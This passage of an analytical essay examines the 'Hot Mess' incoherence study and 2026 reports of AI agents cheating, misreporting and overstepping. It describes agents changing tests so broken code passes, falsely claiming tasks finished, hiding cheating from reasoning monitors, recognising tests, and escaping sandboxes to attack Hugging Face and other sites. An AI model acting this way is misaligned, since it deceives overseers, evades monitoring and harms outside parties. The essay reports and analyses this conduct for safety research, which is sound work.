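Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so the incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, its incoherence also rises from 50 to 90 percent, simply because it fails less often.

Over many tests, the share also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes 90 of 100 tests and always fails the other 10 has an incoherence of zero, while one that passes each test 90 percent of the time fails just as often but has an incoherence of 90 percent. This arithmetic doesn't explain why incoherence rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, because models generally passed fewer tests on the longer tasks, which by itself would have lowered their incoherence.

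On science questions that took more reasoning, bias and variance both rose, but variance rose faster. Systematic error was therefore a smaller share of total error on those questions, even though there was more of it. According to the abstract, future AIs will sometimes cause accidents but be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal." That forecast is about how often AIs will pursue misaligned goals, and a smaller share of systematic error can't establish that they will do so less often.

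### What readers took "incoherent" to mean

The LessWrong user RobertM made the best-known criticism of the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that the researchers had defined "incoherence" as a ratio and then drawn conclusions that depended on the word's ordinary meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it is almost completely incoherent by the study's measure, even though it hardly ever errs and most people would call it extremely coherent. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

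One of the researchers agreed on LessWrong that the term had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised the paper and the blog post. In its ICLR conference abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, "the more incoherent they become." The revised version reports that the models' failures become more incoherent, and renames the measure error-incoherence.

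The researchers replied that RobertM's nearly perfect model would still be safer than one whose errors all pointed the same way, because any goal it wrongly pursued would change from one run to the next. This is reasonable if the two models make the same amount of error. But a high incoherence score doesn't show that systematic error is small, and a single consistent error could cause a disaster.

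RobertM also objected to equating bias with misalignment. In the optimization exercise, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, and the team inferred that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily. RobertM pointed out that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which doesn't show that they had a different objective. He was right, and the problem affects the other tasks too. A model that learned the wrong boiling point from its training text and repeats it in every run has an incoherence of zero on that question, but its systematic error is still an ordinary mistake.

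He also complained that the study excludes, by assumption, AIs that hide their real aims. The team replied that such an AI's behavior would count as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true by definition, but the tests would detect this bias only if the AI acted on its aims while being tested. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would answer exam questions correctly and fix software as asked, so its measured bias would be close to zero. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how likely such an AI is.

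Variance can also be harmless. A good rock-paper-scissors player changes moves unpredictably while pursuing one steady goal. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) makes a related point about questions that are ambiguous or that a model has no reason to answer either way. This may apply to one of the most striking transcripts in the hot mess study, in which Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options in almost every run. The team chose this example because it was among the most variable. The model might have had conflicting tendencies, or it might have had no preference.

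The October study counts a model as incoherent only if its separate answers contradict one another. A model that always replies that a question is unclear counts as holding a single position. The strongest commercial models scored well by this standard. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of examples scored badly, and sometimes gave confused answers about who they were or contradictory explanations of their behavior. Researchers often use such models to study misalignment, and usually report how often the models give bad answers. If the answers contradict one another, a high rate of bad ones doesn't show that training produced a stable bad goal. The incoherence of these narrowly trained models fits Sohl-Dickstein's theory rather well. The commercial models' good scores are weaker evidence against it, because the method is designed to label a model incoherent only on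 strong grounds.

### Accidents and second tries

Hägele and colleagues illustrate an incoherent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If future failures look like this, the remedies are mostly those of industrial safety, such as backup systems, limits on what an agent can do alone, and checks before any irreversible step. This supports Marcus's view that an AI can do great harm without a plan.

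These accidents would have different causes, however. In *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong user distinguishes three. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier. It may never look for information that would have revealed the danger. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly, because its training left a gap in its values. The post proposes repeating the failed runs with the forgotten instruction placed just before the decision, and then with a prompt to ask for more information. Failures that persisted through both changes would point to the model's values. The post predicts that few would persist, but gives no data.

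Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the study's observations but doesn't think organizations should conclude that they can worry about accidents instead of wrong goals. The measure requires a known right answer, which a company that uses AI for open-ended work often doesn't have. Without one, the company could tell whether its AI gives the same advice every time, but not whether the advice is good. This is a sound objection to using the study as a guide for regulation, but the researchers don't recommend ignoring wrong goals, and they want more research on the goals that developers give AI by mistake.

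The study supports skeptics' arguments less than its title suggests. Incoherence describes only a model's failures, so a model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 could still have an incoherence near 100 percent. An agent can also overcome random failures by trying again, but retrying doesn't help with a step it always gets wrong. So if two agents have the same average success rate, the more incoherent one has a better chance of finishing a long plan, as long as nobody notices its failed attempts.

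An agent whose goal changed from run to run, by contrast, might abandon the plan before the next try. The study can't distinguish an agent that keeps the same aim but carries it out badly from one that works well toward changing aims, because both would produce scattered results. In most of the experiments the researchers gave the model its goal, as a question to answer or a program to fix, so they learned more about how steadily models carry out a task than about whether models would keep a goal of their own.

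### Systematic error in tasks that models master

Random error is easier to remove than systematic error. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging over *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias alone. If a model starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging has this effect:

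| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |

The total error falls by almost three-quarters, and nearly all of what remains is systematic. Averaging isn't possible when an agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, but developers can reduce random error in other ways, such as having the agent check its work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do this, because customers dislike a product that works only some of the time. As error rates fall, the remaining errors could therefore be mostly those that repetition and checking don't catch.

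The results for model size support the same conclusion. On easy questions, larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors was systematic. As models improve, more tasks become easy for them. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed treating a simultaneous rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment. Exam errors are a poor measure of the broad coherence he had in mind, but the result isn't reassuring in the way his theory seemed to be.

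The study also left out a source of systematic error that worries its researchers. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The boat-racing agent that circled for points shows the second gap. More skill would have made it better at collecting points, so its variance and the first gap could both have fallen to zero while it still never finished the race, leaving only systematic error.

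Hägele and colleagues think this second part could come to dominate where developers specify goals badly. They did not measure it, because their tasks had right answers and they saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Ordinary work has many such gaps. A programmer wants software that works, but training may reward code that passes the tests, and a capable agent can sometimes pass them by changing the tests. It may do this more consistently as it becomes more skilled.

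## AI agents that cheat and overstep: mistakes, bad engineering or misalignment?

During 2026 the dispute about AI errors moved from false statements to how agents behave. Agents reported finishing work they had skipped, cheated on tests, and broke into other organizations' computer systems. An agent that changes a test so that its broken code passes isn't failing at random, and it may be able to tell that the code is broken. Some observers blamed honest mistakes or careless engineering, while others thought the models were aiming at something other than what people wanted.

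### Work that only looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described problems he saw in everyday use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often left agents to work unsupervised on very hard projects. They oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On the hardest tasks they often cheated without making this clear in their reports. On a few kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

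Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new functions. Its report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Another agent ran a script to set up some computers and got error messages showing that the script had failed, but reported that the job was done.

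Greenblatt tried to prevent this by making agents go through a checklist and have a second AI review their work. When the reviewer found something missing, the first agent would sometimes blame a time limit that didn't exist. He then let agents stop only by declaring that they had completed the whole checklist, and some did so falsely. A confident write-up could also persuade reviewers that the work was good, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place.

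Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Anthropic's coding agent to check 80 files, and the agent reported that it had checked them all when it had opened only 11.

Greenblatt's projects were unusual in that they pushed the models to their limits, and many had results that no program could check. He expected people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see these problems less often.

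### Misalignment or a side effect of training?

Greenblatt calls this behavior misalignment partly because the models often seemed to know enough to report honestly. If he asked one whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. In another case, an agent had built test questions that gave away part of their answers. When he asked to see some of the data, an agent showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed the flaw out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

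This doesn't settle the matter, because a question can draw a model's attention to something it had overlooked. A person who misses a typo on three readings may find it once told it's there. Greenblatt accepts that in many of his examples he can't tell a lack of skill from a wrong aim. The case of the failed script is clearer, since the agent had the error messages in front of it.

He suspects the models had picked up a jumble of habits that score well in training, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". If a grader can't easily check a task, an agent that skips the difficult part and describes the rest confidently may score as well as one that did everything. He doesn't think the models had secret long-term goals or meant to sabotage his work.

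Others explain the same behavior as a correctable side effect of training. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade models' answers tended to prefer long ones because they looked thorough. Models learned to write at length, which is expensive, so developers began to train them to be concise. If developers push that too far, models start doing less than users asked. After a director at the chipmaker AMD audited nearly 7,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent and called it lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

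Some of the damage looks accidental. One developer said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped his company's live database, and that the model later wrote that its tests had deleted the data by mistake.

Pressure to be concise could explain why an agent opened 11 files, but not why it then reported 80. A side effect of training can still be misalignment, and Greenblatt himself mostly blames bad incentives in training. The two sides mainly disagree about how easy the problem is to fix, and the argument from poor control depends on the answer.

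Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that developers would greatly reduce the specific problems he described within a year, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost eliminate them. But he thought similar behavior was very likely to persist in work so hard to check that experts disagree about its quality. Much AI safety research is this hard to check, and he expected companies to hand most of it over to AI. He feared that capable models would produce a lot of sloppy safety research that looks good.

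### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report the results. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety had released CheatBench in October, a separate test that counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes that test.

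| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | | 39% |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini (Google) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| DeepSeek | | 75% |

Cheating rates differ enormously between companies, even among models that were on sale at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and its researchers attributed cheating to how developers train and align their models, according to CyberScoop. If they are right, the low scores are fairly good evidence that developers can control this behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently know how to make a model that seldom cheats in situations like these, and the high scores may reflect a lack of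 effort at other companies.

But the rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's scenarios. It also ranked best on CheatBench, where every other model had a cheating rate of at least 39 percent, whereas OpenAI's models took the top four places on Gray Swan's list. The rankings probably differ partly because GPT-6.2 Astra came out after CheatBench.

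Gray Swan considers even the lowest of these rates too high and wants one very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work. If a company's agents had 1,000 such chances a day, they would act dishonestly eight times at a rate of 0.8 percent and 628 times at 62.8 percent.

A falling rate on a fixed test can also mislead, for a reason Greenblatt raised about Anthropic's measurements. Agents cheat most on tasks that are almost too hard for them, and a fixed test contains fewer of those as models improve. Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can do honestly and cheats on 40 percent of those it can't. If 50 tasks in a test of 100 are beyond it, it cheats on 20. If only five are beyond its successor, the successor cheats on two. The measured rate has fallen by 90 percent, although the new model cheats just as often when it gets stuck. Users will probably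 also give the new model harder work, so it will get stuck more often than the test suggests. A fairer comparison would give each generation tasks that were equally hard for it.

Tests with impossible tasks come closer to this. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin.

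A model that rarely cheats may still often make other kinds of error. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet on Gray Swan's test of cheating, OpenAI's next generation of Astra cheated least and an earlier Google model cheated most. The two tests covered different versions of each company's models, so the comparison is loose.

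Before reaching that low score, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

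This was a better outcome than Bing's in 2023, because OpenAI caught the problem before release and gave up a product over it. It also shows that OpenAI had little control in advance over how the model would behave. The company presumably didn't set out to train a more deceptive model, and it learned how the model behaved by testing it, much as Karnofsky had said of Bing.

### Cheating that a model stops mentioning

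Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for bad behavior, either themselves or with another AI. A model that is about to cheat often writes the plan in its reasoning. Developers may be tempted to train the model not to write such things.

Google did this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run played no part in any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the first two rows below, 100 is the starting level.

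| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the model's reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Features of its solutions that suggest cheating | 100 | 126 |
| Share of cheating that it didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

If those features track actual cheating, it rose from 100 cases at the start to 126 by the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Counting only open talk of cheating would have shown a 61 percent improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

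Skeptics of falling error rates have long worried that developers might remove the errors they can see and leave the rest, and here a company measured this happening. But even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheating in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still have been useful.

Penalties for bad actions can backfire in a similar way. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let *R* be the reward, *F* the penalty and *d* the chance that the monitor catches a violation. If the agent completes the task with probability *h* when it follows the rule and *v* when it breaks it, then breaking the rule pays whenever

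*vR* − *dF* > *hR*

Suppose a hard task carries a reward of 1, and the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time when it follows the rule and 90 percent of the time when it breaks it. If the monitor catches one violation in five, the penalty has to be more than 4 to make following the rule the better policy. If further training teaches the agent to avoid the monitor, which then catches only one violation in 20, the penalty has to be more than 16. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, because the agent learns to treat safety rules as obstacles and gets better at evading them.

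By the same formula, partial credit for honestly reporting failure would reduce the incentive to cheat. A task that gives nothing for "I couldn't do this" rewards cheating, much as most factual tests reward guessing. Suppose the agent in the example gets half the reward for honestly reporting a failure. Its expected reward for following the rule rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and with the first monitor, a penalty of just 1.75 is enough to deter cheating. Too much credit would teach agents to give up on tasks they could do, so developers would have to find a balance.

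Another complication is that models increasingly recognize tests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon's hallucination rate is down by more than two-thirds and that it oversteps its instructions less, but that it is much more aware of being tested. In one test it decided against sabotage because, it wrote, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." Its stated reason might not apply when it doesn't expect anyone to write about what it did.

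### Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere

The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were working on a very hard test, and according to Nolan, the model had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

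Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, gives these figures from OpenAI's technical report. By that account, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day. (In Singal's version, OpenAI heard about the attack from Hugging Face.)

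There had been earlier signs. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says that staff noticed agents getting onto the internet in May and blocked their route, but that agents kept finding new ones through May and June. Agents' messages to one another caused an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with it didn't realize that the agents were communicating.

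In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal.

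Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. The model's task was to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and a configuration mistake let it reach the internet. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, as saying that the model thought the websites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases.

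METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both going beyond the task and some form of deception. Like MIRI's list of examples, METR's can't show how common such behavior is.

### Leaky containment, distorted training or reckless companies

The best-known commentators and the companies themselves explain these events quite differently.

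| | Why the agents did it | What to fix | How bad it could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | They did as asked, and the containment leaked | Security and human oversight | No threat to humanity |
| Daron Acemoglu | Training on narrow measures distorted them | The measures, and the breadth of the models' uses | Increasingly dangerous, though he sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and monitored models would escape control |
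| Cal Newport | Companies ran reckless experiments | Research precautions, through outside intervention | "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" |
| OpenAI | Models used misaligned strategies on hard tasks | Containment, monitoring and alignment | The incident was a "warning shot" |
| Google, on Gemini | The model mistook real websites for part of a test | The testing process | Gemini did the companies no harm |
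| Anthropic, on Claude | "Recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task | Internet access during internal tests | The impact was minimal |

LeCun's explanation is the simplest. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in October, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, horribly designed sandboxes. This fits his wider view that language models are uncontrollable but too weak to threaten humanity.

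He is right that better containment would have prevented the break-ins. But the agents followed their instructions only in the most literal sense. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. People in AI safety call this misalignment, as they do with the boat-racing agent, because the developers meant something else.

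Containment also has to hold against the agents inside it. OpenAI blocked them in May and they found other ways out, so the problem was more than a single overlooked gap.

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, focuses on how companies train models. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, he argues that companies relentlessly train models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed, and get cheating, overconfidence and flattery as a result. He compares the AI behind the Hugging Face incident to a car with an impressive engine and no working steering or brakes, while many people see it as an AI that wants to take control from humans. He thinks companies have improved the engine because that is the part that gets better when they add computing power.

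This is a version of the argument from poor control that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Acemoglu wants companies to train models for particular kinds of work, with carefully chosen measures of success for each. That might help, but the Hugging Face agents already had a narrow task with a narrow measure of success, and the measure was the problem. A model built only for hacking could have made the same choice.

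In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport, a computer scientist and writer, blames the companies' ambitions. He compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He points out that millions of programmers use similar agents with minimal problems, and argues that OpenAI removed restrictions and added dangerous features because it saw a good score on a hacking test as a step toward superintelligence. He expects more such harm if companies carry on as they are, but not extinction, because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine.

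The warnings in May and July strongly support his charge of negligence, but negligence doesn't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face once they had the chance. His claim that the possible harm is limited depends on a forecast about how far language models can go, and the incident is not evidence for that forecast. If he is wrong, the same negligence with a much stronger model could do far more damage.

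OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its list of causes, which Engadget quotes, includes cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation, so its change of view is some evidence for the second.

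Google, by contrast, doesn't regard its incidents as misalignment, because Gemini stopped as soon as it understood what it was doing, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. That distinction is reasonable if the account is accurate. Gemini would have been wrong about a fact and changed its behavior when it found out, whereas OpenAI's agents recognized that they were out of bounds and carried on. But Google chose not to disclose the incidents when they happened, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of what the model understood.

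Much of this disagreement comes from answering different questions. LeCun mainly explains why the agents were able to get out, Acemoglu why they tried, and Newport why a company let it happen. All three explanations could be right. But the three disagree with people in AI safety about whether the same failures would be survivable in a much stronger system.

### Acts that took skill and persistence

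None of these explanations depends on the agents being incompetent. To break into Hugging Face, they had to escape their environment, coordinate, and find and combine weaknesses in two companies' systems. ITPro quotes OpenAI as writing afterward that its models are "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across multiple systems when safeguards are insufficient. The argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous is therefore out of date when applied to hacking.

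The agents kept pursuing the same test answers for days, so unreliability doesn't describe the attack well either. Individual agents were inconsistent, and some refused to go on for ethical reasons, but others continued in their place. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing to take part, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in 1,000. In reality the agents influenced one another, and at least one cited its peers' behavior as a reason to continue. A company that runs agents in large groups therefore needs a much lower rate of misconduct per agent than one that runs them individually.

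*CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, had anticipated something like this. It warned that greater capability might make cheating worse, because better agents can find more complex exploits that are harder to detect. The researchers had already seen this informally as they scaled up training. Because they made the prediction beforehand, it supports the argument from poor control better than an invented court case does. It also fits the UK institute's finding that more capable models don't cheat more often, since each act of cheating can do more harm as skill grows, even if the rate stays the same.

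Skeptics can still reasonably reply that the agents were doing software work, which is what models do best, in an environment with reduced safeguards. The agents were also far from stealthy, sending tens of thousands of messages and causing an outage. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were pursuing anything beyond a good score. That is a long way from a takeover, although the agents were able to carry on because staff didn't understand what they were seeing.

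### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers can test whether an agent made an honest mistake by checking what it could have known at the time. They could give several fresh copies of the model the record of the job up to just before the final report, and ask each a neutral question, such as what state the work is in. If most copies answer that it's unfinished but the original agent reported success, the agent probably knew the work was unfinished. If the copies find the problem only when given a hint, the original agent may have missed it.

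OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident. To test whether incentives cause the cheating, developers could train one model with credit for reporting failure and another without it, then give both the same impossible tasks. If the model trained with credit almost stopped cheating, including on tasks unlike those in training, Acemoglu's diagnosis would look right and the problem fairly tractable. If it kept cheating, developers would have to look for a deeper cause.

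Scott Alexander's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a third kind of experiment, which measures how far the habit of cheating spreads. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible, and called the result Hacker Opus. It cheated readily, and when the researchers recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked a replica of the target. But it was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and gave in only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

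This supports the view that models learn a habit of test-taking rather than a general tendency to behave badly. It also counts against Acemoglu's suspicion that each new measure distorts a model's performance in general, since the distortion here mostly stayed within graded tasks. This is only limited reassurance, because a model may treat ordinary work as graded. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that models develop something like an idea of a grading authority, which shapes their behavior even when nobody is training them.

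Smaller studies give mixed results on how far cheating spreads. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, and its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes this kind of spread more likely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models that had learned to cheat behaved very badly on some wider tests, but not consistently across them.

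Testing LeCun's explanation requires counting attempted escapes as well as successful ones. If leaky containment is the only problem, better sandboxes will end the break-ins. But they would do that even if the agents were trying as hard as ever to get out, so companies should also publish how many attempts their sandboxes stop. If successful escapes fell but attempts did not, that would mean engineers had improved the containment without changing the models' aims.

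LeCun's and Newport's positions would be much harder to defend if agents began using unauthorized access for purposes that outlasted their tasks, such as keeping copies of themselves running or holding on to stolen passwords after a test. MIRI's memo describes a weak example from a pre-release test, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes for later copies of itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, were looking for the answers to a test.
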